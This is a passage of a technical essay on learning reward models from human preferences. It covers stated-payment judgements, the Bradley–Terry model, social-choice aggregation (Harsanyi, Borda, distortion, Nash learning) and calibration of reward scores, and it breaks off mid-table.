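Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators. For each judgement, an annotator saw two replies to a prompt, picked the better one and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. In some cases, the annotators valued the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. The resulting dataset has over 25,000 judgements, and the annotators reported that valuing the improvement added roughly 6–10% to the time each judgement took.

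A reward model can learn from these amounts by minimising

[r(x, better reply) − r(x, other reply) − w]²,

where w is the stated amount, after dividing by the standard deviation of each annotator's answers. The gap between two scores is then an estimate of what the improvement is worth.

A model trained on amounts predicted the amounts in unseen judgements with 55.92% less error than a model trained on simple choices. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the amounts contain information about strength of preference that the choices lack. This may be true, but the test favours the first model, which was trained to minimise this error. Even if the amounts were random, a model trained on them would learn to predict the average amount, while the other model's score gaps could vary widely for unrelated reasons. A fairer test would check how well each model's score gaps correlate with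 the amounts.

They also report that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, and conclude that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. This seems to be a mistake, because the model's logistic curve describes how judgements of one pair vary between occasions. The model doesn't restrict how gaps vary from pair to pair.

The most persuasive experiment used models that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum compared two versions of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on people's judgements without a separate reward model. The usual version, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula, selected the preferred model in 83% of 401 cases, and the version that used stated amounts did so in 90%. In the 48 cases where the two versions disagreed, the one that used amounts was right 92% of the time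 and the usual one 33%. These figures add up to more than 100% because ties counted as right for both. The results are evidence that stated amounts help with trade-offs between prompts, although the models were artificial.

Using amounts also worked much better in a second experiment, which used simulated judgements. But the simulated annotators reported every gap exactly, which people can't do.

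For the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model with seven billion parameters on the real judgements:

| Measure | Choices only | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the reply that the annotator preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, where the better reply had better substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
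| The same, where the better reply had better style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts did better on substance and worse on style, as one would hope. But both models agreed with the annotators only about half the time, which is roughly chance, and the paper gives no margins of error for these figures. The results also depend heavily on a setting that limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. With a weaker limit, the first row became 50% against 65%, and with a stronger one it was 34% for both. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because training on amounts came out ahead or level on the first three rows at every setting.

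### Whether dollars measure importance

Annotators didn't have to pay the amounts they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics as showing that stated and real payments are not very different. If annotators exaggerated every amount by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation would remove the exaggeration. Uneven exaggeration is a more serious worry, for example if people offer large sums for anything that sounds dangerous. Earlier experiments give some grounds for this worry. Students who priced gambles attended mostly to the amount they could win, and people offered about the same sum to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

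The method also assumes that value is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $5 is exactly five times as good as one worth $1. This is reasonable for small sums. But suppose an annotator has $1,000 to spend, and the value she places on money is proportional to the logarithm of how much she has, so that each extra dollar is worth less to her. She then loses about 5.01 times as much value by paying $5 as by paying $1, which is close to what the method assumes. But she loses 693 times as much by paying $500 as by paying $1, not 500 times. The method would therefore underestimate the most important improvements, and it could not value any improvement at more than $1,000.

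It is also unclear whose benefit the amounts measure. Annotators were asked what they would pay to get the better reply, but an annotator who isn't ill gains nothing from correct medical advice. Whitfill and Slocum want the scores to represent the developer's preferences between models, and a developer might care far more about a stranger's safety than the annotator's amount reflects.

### Differences that annotators miss

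The pharmacist chose the wrong dose over the refusal 12% of the time, probably because she sometimes failed to notice that the dose was wrong. She presumably doesn't think a wrong dose is nearly as good as a refusal.

Xing's model allows for this. It assumes that the log-odds of a choice are

η + β · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that the annotator would see if she thought carefully, β is how much attention she pays to it, and η is a default, such as a liking for longer replies or for whichever reply comes first. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which there are no defaults and β is the same for every pair.

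The pharmacist's choices fit at least two explanations without any defaults. One uses the Bradley–Terry scores, and the other uses her gamble scores on a scale from 0 to 10, where D, C, B and A are at 0, 6, 9 and 10:

| Pair | Log-odds | Attention × gap, Bradley–Terry scores | Attention × gap, gamble scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1 × 1 | 1 × 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 × 2 | ⅔ × 3 |
| C over D | 2 | 1 × 2 | ⅓ × 6 |

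If she pays only a third as much attention to errors in the dose as to clumsy wording, the gamble scores fit her choices perfectly. Xing proves that we can't decide between such explanations from comparisons alone. Any scores that put the more popular reply higher in every pair will fit without defaults, and any scores at all will fit with them. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that we can't separate a person's values from her mistakes by observing her behaviour. Neither a larger network nor more comparisons of the same kind would help.

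The ambiguity is worst when choices are close to 50–50. Two replies may be about equally good, or one may contain a serious error that annotators rarely notice. The second case is more dangerous, but a reward model gives the two replies nearly equal scores either way. Detecting a hidden difference also takes many comparisons. The number needed grows with 1/β², so halving the annotators' attention roughly quadruples it.

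Uneven attention can even put replies in the wrong order. Suppose X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and annotators compare each pair 100 times. They choose X over Y 60 times, X over Z 60 times and Y over Z 88 times, so the majority is right about every pair. But when every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their total wins. X wins 120 times and Y wins 128 times, so Y gets the highest score.

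Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Circular patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in data simulated from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores. A share that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so no single set of scores explains the votes exactly. But the best set loses only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, so the Bradley–Terry scores are probably good enough for ranking these models. Xing adds that the votes combine many people and prompts, so the circular patterns may have nothing to do with attention.

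A developer can test for hidden differences by making them easier to see. If the pharmacist could check the dose in a reference book and paid full attention to it, the gamble scores predict she would choose the refusal over the wrong dose 99.8% of the time. If she still chose the refusal only 88% of the time, inattention to the dose would not explain her answers.

### Other signs of a strong preference

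How quickly people choose may also reveal how strong their preference is. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how large each difference was. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but its response time contained a little.

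Response times are hard to use directly, because some people are always fast and some texts are long. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare them only within groups, such as the judgements of one annotator. Their method, ResponseRank, ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest preference to weakest. It then trains the reward model to score the chosen reply higher in every comparison, and so that stronger preferences tend to have larger score gaps. If a group contains only one comparison, this is the same as the Bradley–Terry method. ResponseRank resembles asking people to judge differences, except that it infers the order of the differences from indirect signs.

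On simulated data, ResponseRank needed only 61–83% as many comparisons as the Bradley–Terry method to predict choices equally well. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried three signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of replies. They evaluated the results on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models pick out the better reply. Using agreement among the four people raised the score by 3.0 percentage points. Using annotators' own descriptions of their preferences as "slight" or "clear" raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times worked poorly, perhaps because they included the time annotators spent explaining their choices and filling in other ratings.

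These results are encouraging for accuracy, but they don't resolve the objection about importance. Four annotators will agree about an obvious spelling error as readily as about a dangerous dose, so agreement is another measure of how easily people can tell two replies apart. RewardBench 2 also mainly tests whether a reward model gets the order right. Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring distances separately, using the correlation between the sizes of the learned gaps and the true gaps. They could calculate this in simulations, but nobody knows the true gaps for real replies.

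## One scale for people who disagree

A developer must choose between two replies to a question about a painkiller. The short reply gives the correct dose, and the full reply adds a long warning about blood thinners. Suppose 60% of users take no other medicine and score the short reply 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40% take a blood thinner and score the full reply 1.0 higher. The short reply would win a vote by 60 to 40, but the full reply has the higher average score, by 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34.

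The average makes sense only if both groups' scores are on the same scale. Multiplying the majority's scores by ten doesn't change their preferences, but their gap becomes 1.0, and the average then favours the short reply by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, discusses a related point made by Amartya Sen. If everyone's scores double, the numbers are the same whether people are twice as well off or the unit has halved.

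Using only rankings doesn't avoid the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn every set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must put x above y if x is better for everyone, rank x and y using only people's rankings of those two, and not follow one person regardless of the others. Sen thought the problem was that rankings contain too little information. But as Nebel explains, the impossibility remains even if we have scores for each person, unless we can compare those scores between people.

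### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a group's utility should be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles meet the expected-utility axioms, and that the group's preferences do too. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility is

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c,

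where uᵢ is person i's utility, wᵢ is that person's weight and c is a constant.

To see why, suppose two gambles give each person the same expected utility. Everyone is indifferent between them, so the group is too, and W therefore depends only on the list of individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between any two gambles, each person's expected utility is the average of their utilities for the two gambles, and W is likewise the average of its two values. A biased coin gives weighted averages. Only a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant, averages in this way. If the group also prefers any gamble that someone prefers and nobody opposes, we can choose weights that are all positive.

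The theorem doesn't provide a way to compare different people's utilities, because if we multiply one person's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, W is unchanged. Harsanyi suggested asking what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the group, including having that person's tastes. The answers would fix the weights, but to give them, the chooser would already need to know how to compare being one person with being another.

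Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's sum may not measure total well-being. Suppose ten users each score a clear reply at 1 and a wrong dose at 0, both in utility and in riskless value. Like the cautious pharmacist, they give a refusal a utility of 0.75 but a riskless value of 0.6. Refusing all ten gives a total utility of 7.5 and a total riskless value of 6, while giving seven clear replies and three wrong doses gives 7 on both scales. If riskless value measures well-being, Harsanyi's sum with equal weights picks the option with less well-being. On Sen and Weymark's view, the theorem gives a convenient way to write down the group's preferences but does not establish utilitarianism.

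Harsanyi and John Broome would reply that utilities do measure how good things are for people, for the reasons they gave about gambles. A more modest reply is that the theorem matters whatever the utilities measure. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a medicine, and W is the same whichever patient gets it. W is then also the same if a coin toss decides. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing the coin seems fairer. Anyone who agrees has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions, most naturally the assumption that the group's preferences meet the independence axiom. The more modest reply seems right, but it makes the theorem a test of other views more than a proof of utilitarianism.

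The dispute matters for AI because developers often want a model that maximises average utility. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify this goal.

### Ways to equalise people's scores

Analysts usually make people's scores comparable by rescaling them. Three common methods give different answers about the painkiller:

| Method | Better reply | Assumption about people |
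|---|---|---|
| Give each person's worst option 0 and best option 1 | Short | The gap between best and worst matters equally for everyone |
| Give each person's scores the same variance | Short | The typical gap between options matters equally for everyone |
| Give two reference outcomes the same scores for everyone | Full, if the original scores used such anchors | The difference between the references matters equally for everyone |

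With only two replies, 0-to-1 scaling makes the gap between each user's scores equal to 1, so adding the scores is the same as taking a vote. A user who finds the warning slightly tedious counts as much as one whom it might save from a serious bleed. This is attractive if we want everyone to have equal influence, but less so if we want to do the most good.

The result also depends on which other replies are on the list. Suppose we add a reply with a wrong dose, which everyone ranks last. The majority now scores the wrong dose at 0, the full reply at 0.9 and the short reply at 1. The minority scores the wrong dose at 0, the full reply at 1 and the short reply at 0.2. The full reply now has the higher average, by 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26.

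Equal variance also gives everyone the same gap between two replies, but with more replies it can favour people with unusual preferences. If one person scores four replies at 0, 0, 0 and 1, and another scores them at 0, 0, 1 and 1, setting both standard deviations to 1 makes the gap between the top and bottom scores 2.31 for the first person and 2 for the second. Whitfill and Slocum used a version of this method for stated amounts. The method removes any exaggeration, but also any real difference in how much annotators care.

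Common anchors can preserve such differences. If a serious bleed scores 0 and a safe recovery scores 1 for everyone, the majority can report a gap of 0.1 and the minority a gap of 1.0. But a safe recovery may be worth more to a young parent than to someone dying of another illness. Using money as the scale has the same problem, because a dollar is usually worth more to a poor person than to a rich one.

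Nebel discusses a similar practice in population ethics, where theorists stipulate that a score of 0 represents a neutral life. He finds it unclear how this differs from assuming a more informative scale. The same doubt applies to all three methods here. They are reasonable if we defend the assumption about people, but rescaling alone provides no evidence for it.

### What a single reward model does with disagreement

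Developers rarely choose any of these methods explicitly. They usually pool the annotators' comparisons and fit one Bradley–Terry model. With enough data and a separate score for every reply, the model ranks replies in the same order as a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda described in the eighteenth century. A reply's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen reply.

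Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Let D(y) be the probability of drawing reply y for a comparison, and P(y over z) the share of people who prefer y to z. The fit chooses scores r to minimise

−Σ D(y) D(z) P(y over z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all pairs. The slope of this loss as we change r(y) is

D(y) · Σ D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)],

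where the sum now runs over z. At the minimum the slope is zero, so

Borda(y) = Σ D(z) P(y over z) = Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every reply, so a reply with a higher Borda score has a higher fitted score, and vice versa. The proof covers comparisons of a reply with itself if we count them as ties.

A reply gets a high Borda score by doing well against many others, so compromises tend to score well. The score doesn't directly measure how strongly anyone feels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students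 who need the money.

Whether this happens to the painkiller warning depends on how noisy people's choices are. Suppose a person who scores one reply d higher than another picks it with probability σ(βd), so a larger β means more reliable choices. At β = 1, the majority picks the short reply only slightly more than half the time, while the minority picks the full reply 73% of the time. The short reply then wins only 42% of comparisons, and the fitted scores put the full reply ahead by 0.31, close to the true average gap of 0.34. If everyone always picks the reply they score higher, the short reply wins 60% of comparisons and its fitted score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The fitted order switches at a β of about 16, when the majority picks the short reply five times in six.

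Noise helps here because it makes weak preferences look weak, but it isn't always enough. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of people prefer one option by 1, and the other 30% prefer the alternative by a larger amount, M. If M is 10, the alternative is better on average by 2.3. But even at β = 1, the majority's option wins 51% of comparisons, so the fit favours it, and would still favour it if M were a million.

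They also prove that for normally distributed differences between replies, the fit gives less weight to people whose choices are more predictable, who in general have stronger preferences. They propose fitting scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible, instead of maximising the likelihood. This recovers the average ranking if opinions are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations based on real people, the share of comparisons in which the fitted scores disagreed with the average fell from 12% to 8%. But the painkiller example isn't symmetric, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons like these.

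### How much average value is lost

If a method can't always find the reply with the highest average utility, we can ask how bad its choice might be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the highest average utility available divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over possible populations. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, everyone has the same β, and the data are unlimited. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the average utility available.

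If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

b = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many replies. Suppose β is 5. About 2.5% of people score a special reply at 1 and all others at 0, and everyone else scores the special reply at 0 and all others at 0.01. The few people with a strong preference choose so reliably that they balance the many with a weak one, and every comparison comes out at 50–50. The special reply's average utility is about 0.0247 and the others' is about 0.0098, so it is 2.5 times as good. But the data contain no clue to which reply it is, and with many replies a guess will almost certainly miss it.

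Gölz and colleagues proved that Borda's distortion is at most b². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, proved a limit of 2b for the usual Borda rule, which counts every opponent equally. This is an improvement when b is above 2:

| β | Chance of picking a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
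| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

For large β, Borda's distortion can reach about β, twice the lowest possible. Some developers first take a majority vote on each pair and then fit the model to the results. Halpern and colleagues point out that this ranks replies by how many majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. Alipour and Goyal's limit on its distortion is also 2b. Rules that use only people's first choices can have much higher distortion.

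Bradley–Terry training can also do much worse when developers limit how far the model may move from its starting point, as they usually do. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a popular reply that the starting model almost never gives. The scores will then fit those comparisons well, but fit the few between two other replies less well as a result. The limit stops the model from switching to the popular reply, so it must choose between the other two, whose scores are unreliable. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

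These are worst cases, and results for real populations may be much better. The comparisons between people also depend partly on the assumptions. Because β is the same for everyone, people who choose more predictably get scores that imply stronger preferences, though they may just be more careful.

### Unanimity and near-duplicates

Borda scores respect unanimity. If everyone prefers reply y to reply z, then anyone who prefers z to a third reply also prefers y to it, so y does at least as well as z against every other reply. But a real reward model has to score replies it has never seen, using features they share with other replies, so its scores may not respect unanimity. For example, if a model can detect only length, and longer replies win most comparisons, it will score the longer of two replies higher even if everyone prefers the shorter one.

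Halpern and colleagues describe a more general result by Luise Ge and others. For some features and populations, a model that scores replies by a weighted sum of features reverses a unanimous preference. This holds for a broad class of training losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, and later work extends it to more flexible models. The reversal happens because all comparisons share the same weights, so the fit may get one comparison wrong to predict others better. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, but a developer can easily look for it by checking the fitted scores on pairs where annotators all agree.

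Another problem arises even if every reply has its own score. Suppose the developer adds a refusal to the painkiller replies. The 40% who take blood thinners would rather have a refusal than a reply without the warning, so 60% of users prefer the short reply to the refusal, and 75% prefer the full reply to it. Now add a second refusal with slightly different wording:

| Reply | Average win rate with one refusal | Average win rate with two refusals |
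|---|---|---|
| Short | (60 + 60) / 2 = 60% | (60 + 60 + 60) / 3 = 60% |
| Full | (40 + 75) / 2 = 57.5% | (40 + 75 + 75) / 3 = 63.3% |

The full reply's score rises above the short one's, although nobody has changed their mind about either reply. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the fitted scores can depend on how many versions the sample happened to include.

Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proposed weighting each reply by how much of the space of possible replies is closer to it than to any other. Two similar refusals then share the weight that one would have had. This works if people's preferences change smoothly across that space, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity. For example, two replies that differ only in a decimal point may look almost identical even though following one of them could be fatal.

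Duplicate replies can also weaken guarantees about distortion when those guarantees depend on the number of replies. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) finds that when utilities are weighted sums of features, limits on distortion based on the number of features don't get worse as duplicates are added.

### Doing without a single score

A single score also forces the group's preferences into a ranking, but majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person's ranking is transitive. Suppose 60% prefer the short reply to the full one, 70% prefer the full reply to a refusal, and 60% prefer a refusal to the short reply. Whichever reply gets the highest score, a majority would prefer another.

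One solution, called a maximal lottery, is to choose at random, with probabilities set so that no other choice would beat the result on average. In a circle of three replies, each reply's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins here are 20, 40 and 20 points, so the lottery chooses the short reply half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If one reply beats every other by a majority, the lottery always chooses it.

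Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Two copies of a model compete to give the reply that people would prefer, and the goal of training is an equilibrium, where neither copy can do better by changing its own behaviour. Developers still need to predict which of two replies people prefer, but they don't need to score each reply.

The method achieves the lowest possible distortion, b. To show this, Gölz and colleagues draw straight lines above and below the S-shaped curve σ. If x and y are two ways of choosing replies, this gives

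P(x over y) − ½ ≤ β[¼ · U(x) − ℓ · U(y)], with ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β,

where U is average utility. In equilibrium, the model wins at least half its comparisons with the best available choice, so the right-hand side can't be negative when x is the model and y is that best choice. The best choice's average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the model's, and 1/(4ℓ) equals b. The proof still works when developers limit how far the model may move, as long as the best choice has to obey the same limit.

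However, Nash learning doesn't fix the original problem. If people choose without noise, the short reply beats the full one in 60% of comparisons, so the method always gives the short reply, as a vote would. Exact copies of a reply don't affect the other replies' chances, but near-copies still can. The developer also loses what a score provides, such as a way to say how much better one reply is or to set a minimum standard. Users may reasonably object, too, if an assistant decides by lottery whether to tell them a dose.

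Another option is to keep the score but record how much people disagree about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each reply. Some annotators in their data had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the test used prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. Scoring each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted range reduced this to 13%, but accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66% rather than 68%.

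The simplest solution for the painkiller may be to give different people different replies. If the assistant knows who takes blood thinners, it can give everyone the reply they prefer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that may overlap, and achieves the limit b for every group at once. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. This approach can't help when people must share an outcome.

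### Asking each person more

The lower limit on distortion assumes that each person makes one comparison. If half the users choose a reply with a warning, they might all be indifferent, or half might strongly want warnings and half strongly dislike them. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but asking each person about warnings for two medicines can. About a quarter will choose the warning both times if everyone is indifferent, compared with about half if they are sharply divided.

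Halpern and colleagues report that under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. A developer who knows this mix could combine people's utilities by a rule other than averaging. For example, if one reply gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half of them 3 and the other half 1, the averages are equal, but multiplying people's utilities scores the first reply higher.

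Asking people to pick the best of three replies can also help. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that utilities are normally distributed across a population, and proves that choices among three options can reveal which utilities rise and fall together, while choices between pairs can't. Suppose a short reply and two full replies are equally good on average and equally variable. People then split 50–50 on every pair. When they choose among all three, each reply is the favourite of a third of them if their opinions of the three are unrelated. If the two full replies are near-copies, about half prefer the short reply, and the rest are split between the full ones.

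This is an easy way to learn more about how people disagree, and it could also help developers find near-duplicates. But it doesn't put people on a common scale. In this model, each person picks the reply with the highest utility, so multiplying one person's utilities by ten changes none of her choices, however many replies we show her. The assumption of a normal distribution determines how the gaps between her utilities compare with everyone else's.

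## Calibrating scores to human judgements

Calibrating a reward model's scores to human judgement can mean at least four things, and scores that pass the test for one can fail the tests for the others.

| Meaning | Test |
|---|---|
| Predicted choice rates are right | When the scores predict 88% agreement, people choose the higher-scored reply 88% of the time |
| The zero and the unit have a stated meaning | Replies with the same score as an anchor are about as good as the anchor, whatever the prompt |
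| Raters, prompts and criteria share one scale | A reply's score doesn't depend on who judged it or which questions they answered |
| Scores match considered judgement | The scores still fit after people have checked the facts and thought again |

### Predicted and observed choices

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2 between two replies' scores predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scored reply 88% of the time. Suppose a developer tests this on 600 new pairs with a gap of 2, and annotators choose the higher-scored reply in only 75% of them. In another 400 pairs with a gap of 0.5, the model predicts 62%, but annotators choose the higher-scored reply in 57%. The scores rank the replies sensibly but overstate how predictable annotators' choices are.

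The usual summary of such mismatches is the expected calibration error. The developer groups pairs with similar predictions, takes the difference between the predicted and observed rates in each group, and averages the differences, weighting each group by its size. Here, that gives 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 5 = 9.8 percentage points.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each predicted probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the annotator chose the higher-scored reply and 0 otherwise. In a group with prediction p and observed rate q, it equals

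(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

For the 600 pairs, this is 0.13² + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.204. The first term measures miscalibration, and the second measures how unpredictable the choices in the group are. A model can lower the second term only by getting better at telling easy pairs from hard ones.

Calibration error alone is a poor way to choose between models. If annotators see each pair in random order, a model that always gives the first reply a 50% chance of being preferred has a calibration error of zero but is useless for telling which reply is better. Its Brier score is 0.25, worse than the overconfident model's 0.204 on the 600 pairs.

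Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, repairs the predictions by fitting

P = σ(a · d + b),

where d is the first reply's score minus the second's. The developer chooses the a and b that make a fresh set of choices most probable. A positive b means that annotators favour whichever reply comes first, and without such a bias b is 0. In the example, a rate of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and ln 3 is about 1.10, so the gap of 2 should have been 1.10. This makes a about 0.55. The same factor shrinks the gap of 0.5 to 0.275, which predicts 57%, so it repairs both groups.

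Multiplying the hurried pharmacist's comparison scores of 0, 2, 4 and 5 by 0.55 gives 0, 1.1, 2.2 and 2.75, which preserves the ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps. This rescaling doesn't help someone who only wants the best reply, but it helps a developer who uses the probabilities, for example to send uncertain pairs to a person. It also affects training that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, because shrinking the scores gives the penalty more weight relative to them.

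Sometimes no single factor fits every gap. Suppose people choose the higher-scored reply 62%, 70%, 66% and 75% of the time at gaps of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The smallest gap needs almost no shrinking, while the largest needs a factor of 0.55. Isotonic regression can fit a curve of any shape that never falls as the gap grows. Wherever a group has a lower rate than the one before it, the method merges the two and uses their average. Here the 70% and 66% rates both become 68% if the two groups have equal numbers of pairs. Isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling, which has only two numbers to estimate. It changes only the link function that turns gaps into probabilities, so the scores stay the same.

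In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to a reward model they had trained on users' reactions in real conversations. They fitted the curve on half of a benchmark and tested it on the other half, where the calibration error was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for an older reward model. Accuracy rose to 87% when they kept only the half of the predictions with the largest score gaps. The benchmark's labels defined the correct choices, so the results reflect human judgement only as well as those labels do.

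### Judges that estimate correctness

Some experiments calibrate scores to facts, such as whether an answer to a maths problem is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a judge for this task, a language model with an added component that assigns probabilities to "correct" and "incorrect". They asked the judge each question with the two options in both orders, averaged the results, and fitted the two Platt numbers on 1,024 labelled answers by other models. They then kept those numbers fixed while using the judge's probabilities as rewards to train a small language model.

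During training, the small model wrote 25,600 answers, which Agnihotri and Kapoor compared with the answer key. They did the same with a judge built on the same underlying model, whose probabilities they read from its predictions of the next word:

| | Judge with the added component | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Trained model's accuracy on 500 test problems | 76.8% | 75.5% |

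The small model was 72.2% accurate before training, and random rewards raised this only to 72.8%. Both judges were therefore useful, but the difference between them in the last row could easily be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points). Better calibration had little opportunity to help, because the training method compares eight answers to the same problem, and in 57% of cases all eight were right or all eight were wrong. Each result also comes from a single training run by the company that built the judge.

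The calibration was more accurate for some questions than for others. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the small model usually failed, the judge's average estimate was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. On programming tasks, the Platt parameters fitted on maths answers gave an error of 0.142, and refitting them on 100 programming answers reduced it to 0.090. A developer therefore needs to state which questions and answers a calibration covers. Selecting high-scoring replies changes the mix of answers, which can make the calibration less accurate.

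The probability that a reply is correct doesn't measure its value. Replies A and B both give the correct dose, so a perfect judge of correctness would score them equally, even if one is more useful. Scores can also accurately predict how often people choose one reply over another, but the difference between two scores may not measure how much better one reply is, because people spot an obvious spelling mistake as reliably as a dangerous error.

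### Fixing the zero and the unit

Agnihotri and Kapoor also interpreted an ordinary reward model's score for a single answer as the log-odds that the answer was correct. Interpreted this way, the scores implied a 90% chance of being correct where the true rate was 47%. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so this error is less serious than it looks. Subtracting 2.3 from every score would turn the 90% into 47% without changing any predicted choice between two answers.

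Fixing the scores of two outcomes, called anchors, can give the zero and the unit a meaning. Suppose the pharmacist sets the refusal (C) at 0 and the clear reply (A) at 100, much as health surveys use death and full health as anchors. On this scale, her comparison scores become 67 for the clumsy reply (B) and −67 for the wrong dose (D), and a negative score means "worse than refusing".

A refusal is a convenient anchor for zero because an assistant can refuse any request. To test the anchor, the developer can collect replies that score close to 0 on many types of prompt and ask people whether each reply is better than refusing. They should say yes about half the time for every type. If they nearly always say yes for prompts about poems and no for prompts about medicines, a score of 0 means different things for the two types.

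Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use two quality thresholds instead of two sample replies. Like Thurstone's, their model gives each reply a normal curve, with a mean m and a standard deviation s. The probability that someone prefers x to y is then

Φ((mₓ − mᵧ) / √(sₓ² + sᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, this gives 76%. Means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10 give 76% too, as do means of 101 and 100 with standard deviations of 1. No number of comparisons can tell these cases apart, so both the level of the means and the common scale of the means and spreads remain open.

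Now suppose people also say whether each reply is at least acceptable and whether it is good. The developer gives these thresholds the values τ₁ and τ₂. If a share Φ(z₁) of people call a reply acceptable and a share Φ(z₂) call it good, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and m = τ₁ + s · z₁.

With the thresholds at 0 and 1, some invented answers give:

| Reply | At least acceptable | Good | Mean | Standard deviation |
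|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, clumsy | 84% | 31% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C, refusal | 69% | 40% | 0.67 | 1.33 |

People comparing these two replies would split evenly between them, but their opinions of the refusal vary twice as much as their opinions of the other reply. The developer can learn this from the thresholds, provided the normal curve is right. Two unknown numbers can always be chosen to fit two shares, so the developer would need a third threshold and a good many replies to test the curve.

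Fang and colleagues proved that two thresholds are enough to determine the mean and the spread, and recovered both in simulations where they knew the true values. They then trained reward models on real comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a set of pairs in which one reply counts as better, and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The table gives the accuracy of their models with three billion parameters:

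| Training data | Test | Bradley–Terry | Normal curve, no anchors | Normal curve, two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
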